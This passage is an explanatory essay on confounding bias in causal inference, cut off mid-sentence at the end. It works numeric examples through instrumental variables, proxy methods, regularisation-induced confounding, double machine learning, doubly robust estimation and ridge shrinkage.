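Pearl argues that "confounding bias cannot be detected or corrected by statistical methods alone". He calls a concept associational if it can be defined from a joint distribution of observed variables, as correlation and regression can. Confounding is a causal concept because its definition refers to what would happen under an intervention. Pearl holds that analysts cannot obtain a causal effect from observational data without making a causal assumption, because a probability distribution does not determine how it would change under new conditions. If confounding had an associational definition, they could do so by finding the confounders in the data and adjusting for them. Models A and B prove directly that statistical methods alone cannot detect confounding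 in the two-variable case, because a test that used only X and Y would give the same result for both models.

The common rule of thumb that any variable associated with both treatment and outcome is a confounder fails for variables through which the treatment works. For example, if a degree raises pay by leading to a better job, the job is associated with both but is not a confounder. The rule can also miss confounding. Hartwig and colleagues recount Pearl's example of two fair coins, in which X is 1 if the coins match and Y is 1 if they differ. The coins confound X and Y so that they always take opposite values, yet neither coin alone is associated with X or Y. Searching the recorded variables also cannot rule out an unrecorded confounder.

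Pearl's argument does not rule out tests that make causal assumptions. *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility* (Pearl, 2013) describes tests that can warn an investigator of bias or instability in an estimate. As Hartwig and colleagues explain, one of these tests requires a variable that the treatment doesn't affect but that may affect the outcome. If that variable is associated with the treatment, and also with the outcome among cases with the same treatment, the analyst should reject the claim of no confounding, though passing the test does not establish that claim.

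Hartwig and colleagues propose a test that can support the assumption that the measured covariates are sufficient for adjustment. It requires an accurately measured treatment, covariates that the treatment did not affect, an outcome that came later, and a restriction on how people entered the study. The analyst looks for a covariate that is associated with the treatment given the other covariates, but not with the outcome given the treatment and those other covariates. If one exists, the set of covariates is sufficient. This works because, when there is a hidden confounder, comparing people with the same treatment creates an association between the covariate and the confounder. In Model A, for instance, a case with X = 1 and a high N_X must have a low C, and so tends to have a low Y.

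The test also assumes faithfulness, which means that separate associations do not happen to cancel. If N_X had a direct effect of 2 on the outcome in Model A, Y would equal 3X + N_Y, and N_X would have no association with Y at a given X. The test would indicate no need for further adjustment, even though the regression slope would be 3 and the true effect 1. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a near-cancellation can look exact in a small sample.

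Sample size was a problem in Hartwig and colleagues' own application, which related children's length for their age at two to their IQ at 30 in 2,562 people from a Brazilian birth cohort. Adjusting for eight covariates roughly halved the association, from 0.31 to 0.15 standard deviations. Three covariates passed the test, which suggested that the adjustment was sufficient, but one of them failed a check on faithfulness. If the remaining association had been entirely due to confounding, the other two together would have had only a 65% chance of revealing it. A separate check also supported the adjustment, using type of school as an outcome that length at two was unlikely to affect. Together, these results are moderate evidence against strong confounding.

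*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) aims to find hidden confounding in a single non-linear dataset by comparing two kinds of flexible regression. It notes that existing methods rely on assumptions about the structure of the data, such as linearity or having several sufficiently different environments. No method of this type could tell Models A and B apart, because their data are identical. A test can do more if it also has data from a randomised trial, as in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025).

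### What restores identification

To recover the effect of 1 in Model A, an analyst needs either to change how X is determined or to know something beyond the joint distribution of X and Y. Each usual method relies on a causal assumption that the analyst cannot fully check from the data.

If a researcher assigns X at random, the equation X = C + N_X no longer applies. Cov(X, C) becomes zero, so the omitted-variable term disappears and the regression slope is 1. The researcher doesn't have to measure C or even know what it is. Randomisation guarantees that the assignment is independent of C, but not that it affects the outcome only through the treatment. Taking part might change people's behaviour, or those doing badly might leave the trial, and the analyst usually has to assume that neither distorts the comparison.

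If the records include the confounder C, a regression of Y on X and C gives the right coefficient of 1, provided that no other confounder remains. This assumption is called ignorability. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) doubt that it is often true, because covariates are at best imperfect measurements of the forces behind treatment and outcome. For example, doctors treating HIV used to decide when to start drugs partly from a count of CD4 immune cells. The count is an error-prone measurement of the immune system at one moment, but the immune system's actual state affects how the disease progresses.

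Measurement error can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose the analyst of Model A records W = C + N_W, where N_W is another independent standard normal variable. The best guess of C from X and W is (X + W)/3, so regressing Y on X and W gives X a coefficient of 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67. Adjusting for this noisy measurement removes only a third of the bias, even with unlimited data.

**An instrument.** An instrumental variable V affects X but has no connection with Y except through X. If Y = bX + aC + N, then

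Cov(V, Y) = b Cov(V, X) + Cov(V, aC + N) = b Cov(V, X), so b = Cov(V, Y) / Cov(V, X)

If a school-leaving law raised average schooling by half a year and average pay by 4%, the estimated return to schooling would be 4% divided by 0.5, or 8% a year. In Model A, N_X is a valid instrument. Its covariance with both X and Y is 1, so dividing one covariance by the other gives the true effect of 1, whereas adjusting for N_X moved the estimate from 2 to 3.

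The data can show whether V is correlated with X, but the analyst has to assume that V is independent of the hidden confounders and has no direct effect on Y. For example, the equation Y = 3X − 2N_X + N_Y describes Model A's data, but it could also describe a world with no hidden confounder, in which X has an effect of 3 and N_X has a direct effect of −2. The joint distribution of all three recorded variables is the same in both worlds, so the answer of 1 depends on assuming that N_X has no direct effect. The data can occasionally rule an instrument out. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013) derives inequalities that the observed distribution must satisfy if an instrumental model is correct, though satisfying them doesn't prove the model right. If the effect differs between people, the ratio needs a further assumption, such as that the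 instrument doesn't raise treatment for some people and lower it for others.

**Proxies of the confounder.** A single noisy measurement of C was not enough, but two can be, if the analyst uses them in different ways. Let Z = C + N_Z be a second measurement with its own independent error. Simply adding both W and Z to the regression gives X a coefficient of 1.5, which still contains half the bias. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues instead describe a method with two stages. The analyst first predicts W from X and Z. Call the prediction Ŵ. Because the error in W is unrelated to X and Z, Ŵ is also the best prediction of C from X and Z, in this case (X + Z)/3. Averaging the outcome equation over cases with the same X and Z then gives

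E[Y | X, Z] = X + 2Ŵ

so a regression of Y on X and Ŵ recovers the effect of 1. C never needs to be recorded, and W could measure it on an unknown scale, because the coefficient of Ŵ would adjust.

The method requires Z to be unrelated to the outcome, given the treatment and the confounder, and W to be unrelated to both the treatment and Z, given the confounder. In the HIV example, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues suggest that the CD4 count could serve as Z. A cognitive test score could serve as W, since cognitive impairment may affect both whether patients start treatment and how they fare. These conditions involve an unobserved variable, so researchers cannot verify them from the data. The proxies must also vary enough with the confounder to distinguish its values.

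In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) prove that two suitable proxies can identify the effect without assuming linearity or any other specific functional form. This holds even when researchers cannot tell from the data how accurately the proxies measure the confounder. With only one proxy, researchers can still test whether the treatment has any effect.

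Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, present a method that does not require deciding which proxy plays which role. It needs at least three proxies that are independent of one another given the confounder, and it assumes that the confounder takes a limited number of values. In data on smoking during pregnancy and birth weight, it recovered a hidden variable with three values, which they interpret as socioeconomic classes. Researchers have also tried to infer a hidden confounder from several simultaneous treatments, without proxies. Saha and colleagues note that the conditions for this are disputed, and *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) recommends a two-proxy method as one alternative, partly because the other treatments can often supply one of the proxies.

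### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

An instrument or a pair of proxies is meant to keep hidden confounding from biasing the estimate. Huang and McCartan show that this depends on the method's assumptions holding exactly. Small violations cause more bias when the hidden confounder has a stronger effect on the outcome.

Suppose an instrument V has a direct effect d on the outcome and some correlation with C. Without other covariates, the error in the ratio estimate is

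[d Var(V) + a Cov(V, C)] / Cov(V, X)

The error in the instrumental-variable estimate is the confounder's effect on the outcome, a, times the instrument's covariance with the confounder, divided by the instrument's covariance with X. A weak instrument magnifies this error because it makes the denominator small. For example, let the instrument V have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1 with C, and let a = 2 as in Model A. If X = C + V, the error is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. If V has only a tenth of that effect on X, with other noise making up the difference, the error is 0.2/0.2 = 1, the same as with ordinary regression.

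Like an instrument, the proxy Z biases the estimate if it directly affects the outcome. If the proxy W is related to the treatment for some reason other than the confounder, the resulting error grows with the confounder's effect on the outcome. In Model A, if W also rose by 0.1 for each unit of X, the two-stage method would give 0.8 instead of 1. If C's effect on Y were also doubled, it would give 0.6.

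Huang and McCartan applied their analysis to data that Hager and Krakowski collected on secret-police surveillance in communist Poland, to study whether more agents in a municipality made individual protests, such as refusing to work on Saturdays, more or less common. Hager and Krakowski used the number of local priests who secretly cooperated with the police as an instrument, because they considered the Church's assignment of priests to parishes close to random. Huang and McCartan used the same variable as the treatment proxy, and former Russian occupation of the area as the outcome proxy. They also calculated a robustness value for each method, which is the smallest violation of the method's assumptions, as a share of variance explained, that could reduce the true effect to zero.

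| Method | Estimated effect on protest, in standard deviations | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for measured variables | −0.296 | 0.331 |
| Instrument | −0.805 | 0.017 |
| Proxies | −0.627 | 0.011 |

All three methods suggest that surveillance reduced individual protest, but their estimates differ greatly in size. To cancel the adjusted estimate, a hidden confounder would have to explain about a third of the remaining variation in both surveillance and protest. Violations of less than 2% could be enough to cancel the instrument estimate or the proxy estimate. When Huang and McCartan treated each measured covariate in turn as the hidden confounder, the resulting violations were several times larger than those needed to cancel the instrument and proxy estimates, but well below the level needed to cancel the adjusted estimate.

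This does not prove that adjustment has the least bias. The comparison assumes a linear model, and a hidden confounder may differ from the measured ones. For example, the police may have sent more agents to places with a history of unrest. But if the instrument is valid, the gap of about 0.5 between its estimate and the adjusted one must come mainly from hidden confounding. By Huang and McCartan's calculation, the confounder's partial correlation with surveillance would then have to be at least 15 times that of population, the strongest measured covariate by this measure. Someone who prefers the instrument should be able to suggest what that confounder might be.

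## What goes wrong when the confounders are measured but modelled badly?

An analyst who has measured every confounder still has to model how the confounders relate to the outcome or the treatment. A bad model can leave the estimate as wrong as if the analyst had never measured the confounders.

Suppose that a measured variable Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance of treatment is 3/4 for people with Z = −1 or Z = 1, and 1/4 for people with Z = 0. The outcome is Y = Z² for everyone, so the treatment has no effect. Z might be body weight, recorded as low, normal or high, where an illness affects people at both extremes and doctors mostly treat those people. In a population of 1,200, the numbers would be

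| Z | Treated | Untreated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 300 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 1 |

Of the 700 treated people, 600 have an outcome of 1, and of the 500 untreated people, 200 do. An analyst who ignores Z would therefore estimate an effect of 6/7 − 2/5 = 16/35, or about 0.46.

Regressing Y on both X and Z, the usual way to "control for" Z, still gives X a coefficient of 16/35. The outcome is equally high at both ends of Z's scale, so the best straight line in Z is flat. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same value of Z gives the correct answer, 0.

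The regression on X alone has confounding bias because E[Y | X] differs from the causal function. The regression on X and Z does not, because E[Y | X, Z] = Z², which correctly does not depend on the treatment. Its error is entirely statistical bias, since a linear model cannot reproduce Z². Both regressions are wrong by the same amount, but a more flexible model would correct only the one that includes Z. Whether an error counts as confounding bias or statistical bias therefore depends on which variables the model conditions on, and this can change if a confounder is in the training data but unavailable when someone uses the model.

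Routine checks could miss the problem. Z averages 0 in both the treated and untreated groups, so they look balanced. Its regression coefficient is also 0, so an analyst might conclude that Z is not a confounder.

### Why misspecification harms effects more than predictions

A predictive model is mostly used to estimate outcomes for people who get the treatment that is usual for people like them. Estimating a treatment effect also requires predicting the same people's outcomes under the other treatment, which few similar people in the data may have received. If doctors treat most severe cases, for example, the model has to learn how severe cases fare without treatment from a small and unusual group.

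*Undersmoothing Causal Estimators with Generative Trees* (Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke, 2022) describes this as covariate shift. The relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same, but the model's training inputs have a different distribution from the inputs for which the analyst needs predictions.

Suppose equal numbers of patients have a severity score z of 0, 1, 2 or 3. The outcome is z², and the treatment again has no effect. Doctors treat 10% of patients who score 0 or 1 and 90% of those who score 2 or 3. The analyst fits one straight line to the treated patients and another to the untreated, then subtracts the second line from the first.

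| Severity | Share treated | True outcome | Line for untreated | Line for treated | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | −0.54 | −2.51 | −1.97 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.80 | 1.15 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 90% | 4 | 4.15 | 4.80 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 90% | 9 | 6.49 | 8.46 | 1.97 |

On new patients from the same population, the two lines would explain 94% of the variance in outcomes. But the treatment effects estimated from them range from a decrease of about 2 in the mildest cases to an increase of about 2 in the most severe. Each line is least accurate where its own group has few patients. The line for untreated patients has a mean squared error of 0.74 among untreated patients, but 2.89 when used to predict what treated patients' outcomes would have been without treatment.

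The errors in the estimated effect average zero across all patients because the example is symmetrical, but they average about 1.05 among the treated patients. An estimate of the average effect can therefore be right even when the estimates for particular kinds of patient are badly wrong.

Machlanski and colleagues give a similar example, in which many learning algorithms would treat the scarce cases as outliers. A model that smooths over these cases has a larger error than one that fits them closely, by 0.44 for the average effect and 0.77 for individual effects.

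A common remedy gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for their characteristics. Machlanski and colleagues argue that weighting works well for average effects but doesn't correct the shape of the model, so estimates of individual effects can still be wrong. Their method uses decision trees to divide the treated and the untreated into groups of similar people, and adds the same number of artificial cases to each group so that sparse regions count for more. In their experiments, it was competitive with weighting on average effects and significantly better on individual ones. But because the artificial cases imitate real ones, they can't show how a kind of person who never gets the treatment would respond to it.

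Simulations that compare estimators often favour the method their designers have in mind. Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *All models are wrong, but which are useful?*, tried to avoid this by drawing thousands of data-generating processes at random, each with a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and six measured confounders. They compared two estimators built on conventional regression models with two built on machine learning. The machine-learning estimators had substantially less bias in large samples with interactions and non-linear relationships, and did almost as well as the conventional ones in small, simple settings. This is good evidence for using flexible models when the confounders are few and discrete. It is less informative about poor overlap, because the simulation excluded cases where some kinds of people were very unlikely to be treated.

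### How regularisation brings confounding back

Flexible models can learn a curve like Z², but they usually need regularisation to avoid fitting noise. The partially linear model shows what regularisation does to an effect estimate:

Y = θX + g(Z) + U

X = m(Z) + V

Here θ is the effect of the treatment, which is the same for everyone in this model. The function g describes how the measured confounders affect the outcome, and m describes how they affect the treatment. U and V are the remaining influences, which average zero at every value of Z and are unrelated to each other. Statisticians call g and m nuisance functions because the analyst needs them only to estimate θ.

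An obvious approach is to learn an estimate ĝ, subtract it from the outcome and fit a straight line to the relationship between what is left and the treatment. If the analyst learns ĝ from separate data, the slope in a large sample is

θ + Cov(X, g(Z) − ĝ(Z)) / Var(X)

This is the omitted-variable formula with the part of g that the model failed to learn as the omitted variable. Regularisation makes ĝ differ systematically from g, so the missing part tends to be correlated with the treatment. In the example with Y = Z², a model that shrinks the pattern by 20% towards its mean leaves 20% of the original bias, or about 0.09.

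Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas (2026), in *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis*, call this problem regularisation-induced confounding, a term from earlier work by Hahn and colleagues. It can occur even if the data include every confounder and the outcome model is correctly specified. It is most likely with confounders that predict the treatment strongly but the outcome only weakly.

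For example, let the confounder Z be a standard normal variable, let the treatment be X = Z + V, where V has variance 0.25, and let the outcome be Y = θX + 0.1Z + U, where U has variance 1. Z explains 80% of the variance of X. But once a model includes X, leaving out Z raises the expected squared error in predicting Y only from 1 to 1.002. In a sample of 1,000, the estimated coefficient of Z would typically be about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so a lasso or a significance test would often drop Z. The estimate of θ would then be too high by 0.08, almost three standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about one time in five.

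Jacobs and colleagues simulated a harder version of this problem, with 100 people and 500 measured variables. Five variables were strong confounders, and between one and 20 were weak. In the equations that generated the data, each weak confounder had twice the weight of a strong one in determining the treatment, but a quarter of the weight in determining the outcome. They compared three methods that average many decision trees and aim to estimate how the treatment's effect varies between people.

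One of the methods favours trees that use only a few variables. As the number of weak confounders increased, its error rose sharply and its intervals contained the true effect less often. Jacobs and colleagues' method keeps every variable but shrinks small contributions, and its error stayed stable. The error of an older method with weaker regularisation also stayed stable, but its intervals were much wider than necessary. The simulation was designed to produce this kind of confounding, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, only that two regularised methods can respond very differently to the same weak confounders.

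### Which learners are most affected?

In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) compared four common types of learner. In their main simulation, one variable raised the outcome by 1 per unit, and a second had no effect but was correlated with the first at 0.9. If the second is the treatment and the first is a confounder, any effect a learner attributes to the treatment is bias. They measured each learner's estimated effect by changing a variable slightly for each of 1,000 cases and averaging the change in the prediction.

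The treatment had no effect, but the models attributed some to it. Random forests attributed the most, followed by the elastic net (a linear regression with two kinds of shrinkage penalty) and boosted trees. A random forest chooses each split from a random selection of the variables. When the selection leaves out the confounder, the forest may split on a correlated variable instead. This makes the trees more varied and can improve predictions, but it shifts part of the confounder's effect to the treatment.

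A neural network with no explicit regularisation was almost unbiased. When Pichler and Hartig trained it with dropout, which disables a random 30% of units at each training step, its bias was similar to that of the random forest and the elastic net. When the two variables had a correlation of 0.99, even the network without dropout could not fully separate their effects. Neural networks and boosted trees also needed far more training steps to separate the effects of strongly correlated variables than to predict well. The usual practice of stopping training when held-out loss no longer improves could therefore leave confounding in the estimate.

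In another experiment, Pichler and Hartig tuned the learners with 100 variables and as few as 50 cases. The best settings for estimating effects differed from the best settings for predicting outcomes, but using the predictive settings made the effect estimates only slightly worse. This is reassuring, because analysts of real data don't know the true effects and can only tune for prediction. However, all the true relationships in these experiments were linear. Ordinary regression was unbiased in the large samples and would have been the better choice there, so the results are more useful for ranking the learners' biases than for deciding whether to use machine learning.

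### Double machine learning

The weak confounder in the earlier example is easy to miss in a model of the outcome but hard to miss in a model of the treatment, since it explains 80% of the treatment's variance. Double machine learning therefore models both. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed it as a general method from older statistical ideas. For the partially linear model, it works as follows:

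1. Divide the data at random into several parts, or folds. Five or ten is common.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, train one model to predict the outcome from Z and another to predict the treatment from Z.
3. For each person in the fold set aside, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual outcome and the predicted treatment from the actual treatment. The differences are called residuals.
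4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been set aside once.
5. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

If both models are ordinary linear regressions fitted to the full sample, this gives the same coefficient as regressing Y on X and Z. The advantage appears when the models are flexible and slightly wrong.

Write ℓ(Z) for the true mean outcome at Z, without regard to treatment. Let Δℓ be the difference between ℓ(Z) and the model's prediction, and let Δm be the corresponding difference for the treatment. The outcome residual is then θV + U + Δℓ, and the treatment residual is V + Δm. Since U and V average zero at every Z, most of the products average zero, and the slope in a large sample is

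θ + (E[Δℓ Δm] − θ E[Δm²]) / (E[V²] + E[Δm²])

Every term in the error contains the product of two modelling errors, so if each model is wrong by a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

We can use the example with Y = Z² to compare this with the simpler approach of subtracting only ĝ. Suppose each model shrinks the true pattern towards its mean by the same share.

| Share of the pattern missed | Bias after subtracting ĝ only | Bias of double machine learning |
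|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 50% | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| 20% | 0.091 | 0.023 |
| 10% | 0.046 | 0.006 |

The top row shows what an analyst would get by using straight lines for both models. Double machine learning does not reduce the bias if both models miss the pattern completely, but its bias falls much faster as the models improve.

This matters because a regularised model usually improves slowly as the data grow, while the random error in an estimate of θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 cases, 1/√n is 0.01, and a modelling error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) would be around 0.1. That error would dominate the random error if it entered the estimate directly, but the product of two such errors is only around 0.01. The usual theory therefore requires both modelling errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

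Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that no known method can meet that requirement for a function of many variables unless the function has some simplifying structure, such as depending on only a few of them. They add that many of the theoretical guarantees do not cover standard software with its default settings.

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrated the method with random forests in a simulation where g was a smooth function of a few variables, which should have suited the forests. Subtracting only ĝ still gave estimates that were clearly too high, while double machine learning gave estimates centred close to the true effect on the same simulated data.

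### Why the data have to be split

Dividing the data into folds and rotating them in this way is called cross-fitting. It prevents a different error, which arises when a model partly memorises the data it was trained on. The model's prediction for each person in that data then includes some of the treatment's effect on that person, so subtracting the prediction removes that part of the effect from the residual.

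Chernozhukov and colleagues give an artificial example in which the estimate of g is perfect except that it includes a small fraction of each training case's deviation from g. If this fraction is n^(−1/4), it is 10% with 10,000 cases, and an analyst who used the same cases for both stages would estimate an effect 10% too low. If θ and the variances of U and V are all 1, that bias is about ten standard errors. With 100 million cases, the bias would be only 1%, but about 100 standard errors. Cross-fitting removes the bias because the model is fitted without the cases in the fold set aside.

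In an instrumental-variable analysis, overfitting can bring back hidden confounding. The analyst predicts the treatment from the instruments to isolate variation unrelated to the hidden confounder. If the model fits the treatments in the sample too closely, its predictions also contain the confounded variation.

Ahrens and colleagues simulated data with 1,000 cases and 200 instruments, of which only six affected the treatment. The true effect was zero, and ordinary regression overestimated it by about 0.5. Boosted trees without cross-fitting overestimated it by 0.37 on average, so overfitting brought back about three-quarters of the confounding bias. None of the trees' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 1,000 repetitions. With cross-fitting, the same kind of trees had an average error of −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained the true effect.

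Splitting the data adds some randomness to the estimates. When Ahrens and colleagues estimated the effect of a hospital admission on patients' medical spending from about 400 observations, five random splits gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486. The range was about 30% of the standard error, so it did not change the conclusion. Ahrens and colleagues recommend repeating the estimation with several splits and reporting the median.

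### Double robustness

The partially linear model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. For a treatment that people either get or don't, an alternative estimator allows the effect to vary. It uses a model μ(x, Z) of the outcome at each treatment level and a model m(Z) of the probability of treatment. The analyst calculates the following for each person and averages the results:

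μ(1, Z) − μ(0, Z) + X(Y − μ(1, Z)) / m(Z) − (1 − X)(Y − μ(0, Z)) / (1 − m(Z))

The difference μ(1, Z) − μ(0, Z) is the outcome model's estimate of the effect. The other terms correct this estimate using the model's errors on observed outcomes. Dividing by the probability of treatment gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely, because they represent many similar people who were treated differently.

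This is a doubly robust estimator, like the one Genbäck and de Luna studied, so it needs only one of the two models to be correct. In the example with Y = Z², an outcome model that is linear in Z predicts 6/7 for everyone with treatment and 2/5 for everyone without it. A treatment model that is linear in Z gives everyone the same 7/12 probability of treatment.

| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimated effect |
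|---|---|---|
| Linear in Z | Linear in Z | 16/35 |
| Linear in Z | Correct | 0 |
| Correct | Linear in Z | 0 |

With the linear outcome model and the correct treatment model, the weighted errors average 2/3 − 6/7 = −4/21 for the treated and 2/3 − 2/5 = 4/15 for the untreated. The total correction is −4/21 − 4/15 = −16/35, which exactly cancels the outcome model's mistake. If the outcome model is correct, its errors in this example are all zero, so the weights don't affect the estimate.

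The bias of a doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the errors in its treatment and outcome models. This property is more useful than the two chances to choose the right model that double robustness is often said to offer, because with real data both models are probably somewhat wrong. Rudolph and colleagues note that the product will generally be smaller than either error alone if both are small. The regression of residuals on residuals has a similar advantage, but it is not fully doubly robust. If the treatment model is wrong, the term −θ E[Δm²] biases the estimate towards zero even when the outcome model is perfect.

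Ahrens and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan, and the outcome was the household's net financial assets. They kept the households' real characteristics and generated new treatments and outcomes from models fitted to the real data, with a true average effect of $6,889. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, and all the estimators used random forests.

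| Estimator | Average overestimate | Average size of error | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only, cross-fitted | $595 | $701 | 83% |
| Treatment model only, cross-fitted | $756 | $924 | 85% |
| Doubly robust, not cross-fitted | $142 | $509 | 91% |
| Doubly robust, cross-fitted | $47 | $502 | 94.5% |

Combining the two models removed most of the bias, and cross-fitting removed most of the rest. The improvement in any single study would be smaller, because random error was still about $630 in a sample of this size, and the average size of the error fell by 28% compared with using the outcome model alone. In a much larger sample, random error would shrink and the difference in bias would matter more.

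### What these methods still depend on

Neither double machine learning nor double robustness corrects for hidden confounding. A confounder missing from Z contributes to both U and V, so they are correlated. The slope is then wrong by E[UV] / E[V²] even if both models are perfect. In the example with Y = Z², an analyst who never recorded Z would get 16/35 even after following every step correctly.

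The choice of learner also affects the estimate, even with the same data and method. Ahrens and colleagues used 258,352 jobs posted on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to estimate how the reward affects the time it takes to fill a job. The confounders included the text of each job's description, which a language model had converted into numbers. Double machine learning with 12 different learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. Taken literally, a 1% higher reward shortens the time by 3.9% according to the lowest estimate and lengthens it by 2.1% according to the highest.

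Checking how well each learner predicted unseen data narrowed the range of estimates considerably. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85% of the variance in the time to fill a job and 74% of the variance in rewards, and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. The extreme estimates came from neural networks that explained less than 4% of the variance in times. Those estimates also had standard errors of about 3, which made them too imprecise to be convincing. A weighted combination of all 12 learners gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020.

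Predictive accuracy is therefore a useful way to choose between learners, because it measures how well they have learned the nuisance functions. But it would not show whether better-paid jobs were also harder in ways missing from their descriptions.

### When a learned summary loses a confounder

Text, images and long medical records contain too many details for an analyst to adjust for each one, so many methods first learn a representation, a shorter list of numbers that summarises the data, and then adjust for that. If the representation discards part of a confounder, people with the same representation can still differ in ways that affect both treatment and outcome.

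In the example with Y = Z², a representation could safely merge Z = −1 with Z = 1, because people in these two groups have the same outcome and the same chance of treatment. Merging Z = 0 with Z = 1 would bias the estimate. In the merged group, three-quarters of treated people have an outcome of 1, compared with a quarter of untreated people, so the treatment appears to have an effect of 1/2. The merged group is two-thirds of the population and the remaining group shows no effect, so the estimated average effect is 1/3. Adjusting for the original Z would give the true effect, which is zero.

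A general formula for this bias comes from work by D'Amour and Franks, which van Veen (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Confounding Bias in Feature Representations*, set out to test. Let d be the representation, let p(d) be the share of people with that representation who get the treatment, and let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes that a person would have with and without it. The estimated average effect minus the true one is

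E[Cov(Y₁, X | d) / p(d) + Cov(Y₀, X | d) / (1 − p(d))]

In the merged group, both covariances are 1/8 and p(d) is 1/2, so the expression inside the expectation is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as before. The bias is zero if ignorability holds among people with the same representation.

How a model learns its representation affects what it discards. A model trained only to predict the outcome may drop weak confounders for the same reason a lasso does. To improve overlap, some methods penalise differences between the representations of treated and untreated people. Confounders differ between the two groups, so a strong penalty can remove the information needed for adjustment. In the extreme case, a representation that is the same for everyone is perfectly balanced but useless for adjustment, and in the example it would bring back the full bias of 16/35.

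Other methods train the representation to predict the treatment as well as the outcome. This is closer to the idea behind double machine learning, and it makes the representation more likely to retain weak confounders. Ahrens and colleagues did something similar with the job descriptions by adapting the language model separately to predict rewards and times.

In simulations with poor overlap, van Veen found that the formula was a suitable measure of confounding bias in a representation, and that methods that reduced this bias estimated the average effect better. The study compared only two methods of learning representations, which is too few to determine which training objective is best. Calculating the bias exactly requires both potential outcomes for each person, which are available only in simulated data.

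A representation can fail even if it was not trained on the wrong objective. Hu and He's matching method summarises each person in two numbers. They state that the method also assumes this summary is adequate, which does not follow from having measured all the confounders. They tested the method on a job-training programme for which a randomised experiment had found an effect of $1,794 on participants' earnings. The method found matches for 84% of the 185 participants. Matching each of them with a randomly chosen person who had similar values of the two numbers gave an estimate $908 too low. Choosing, from the same candidates, the person who was most similar on all the measured characteristics gave an estimate $135 too high. The sample was so small that broad ranges of values counted as similar, and some of the improvement may have come from correcting for this rather than for information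 that the two numbers had lost.

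## Can shrinking a model's coefficients reduce confounding bias?

Shrinkage can reduce confounding bias when confounding has made the coefficients too large, because it adds a statistical bias in the opposite direction. In Model A, one of the two models that no dataset can separate, raising X by one unit raises Y by 1, but the regression slope is 2. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared slope to the squared error. With unlimited data, the slope that minimises the total is

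Cov(X, Y) / (Var(X) + λ) = 4 / (2 + λ)

At λ = 2 the slope is 1, which is correct. The confounding bias is still −x, but the penalty has added a statistical bias of +x.

If the confounder's coefficient in the outcome equation is −1 instead of 2, the covariance is 1 and ridge regression gives 1/(2 + λ). Without a penalty, the slope is 0.5, half the true effect, and any positive λ makes it smaller still. Only a negative penalty, λ = −1, would give the true effect. The same thing can happen when doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients. Suppose the drug lowers a risk score by 2 points, but the patients who take it would otherwise have scored 1 point higher than the rest. Regression estimates a reduction of 1 point, and shrinkage would understate the benefit further.

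It also matters which coefficients the analyst shrinks. Shrinking the coefficient of a measured confounder causes regularisation-induced confounding. *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) relates this problem to Linero's argument that some common Bayesian models unintentionally place a very high prior probability on there being almost no selection bias.

### Why cross-validation cannot choose the penalty

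Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which keeps the value with the lowest loss on held-out data. In Model A, the expected losses are

| λ | Slope | Expected loss on held-out data | Expected loss under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.89 | 5.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

With enough data, cross-validation would choose λ = 0, which has the highest loss of the four under intervention. In a small sample, it might choose a positive λ to limit the effect of noise, but the chosen value would approach zero as the sample grew.

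Model B has no confounder and gives exactly the same held-out losses, but the right choice for it is λ = 0. Any rule for choosing λ from X and Y alone therefore needs an assumption about the confounding.

### Confounding as a kind of overfitting

In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) proposed such an assumption for data with many treatment variables, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Here b is the list of causal coefficients, Γ is the list of confounding coefficients, and regression estimates their sum, w = b + Γ.

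Overfitting also makes regression find b plus an error, because the noise in a small sample is slightly correlated with the treatments by chance, even without confounding. The error has the same formula in both cases and depends on the covariance between the treatments and everything else that affects the outcome. Chance covariance tends to shrink as the sample grows, but covariance due to confounding remains however large the sample is. Janzing's idea is that a penalty which reduces the error should work for either source of covariance.

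He makes the analogy exact with a model that generates confounded data as follows:

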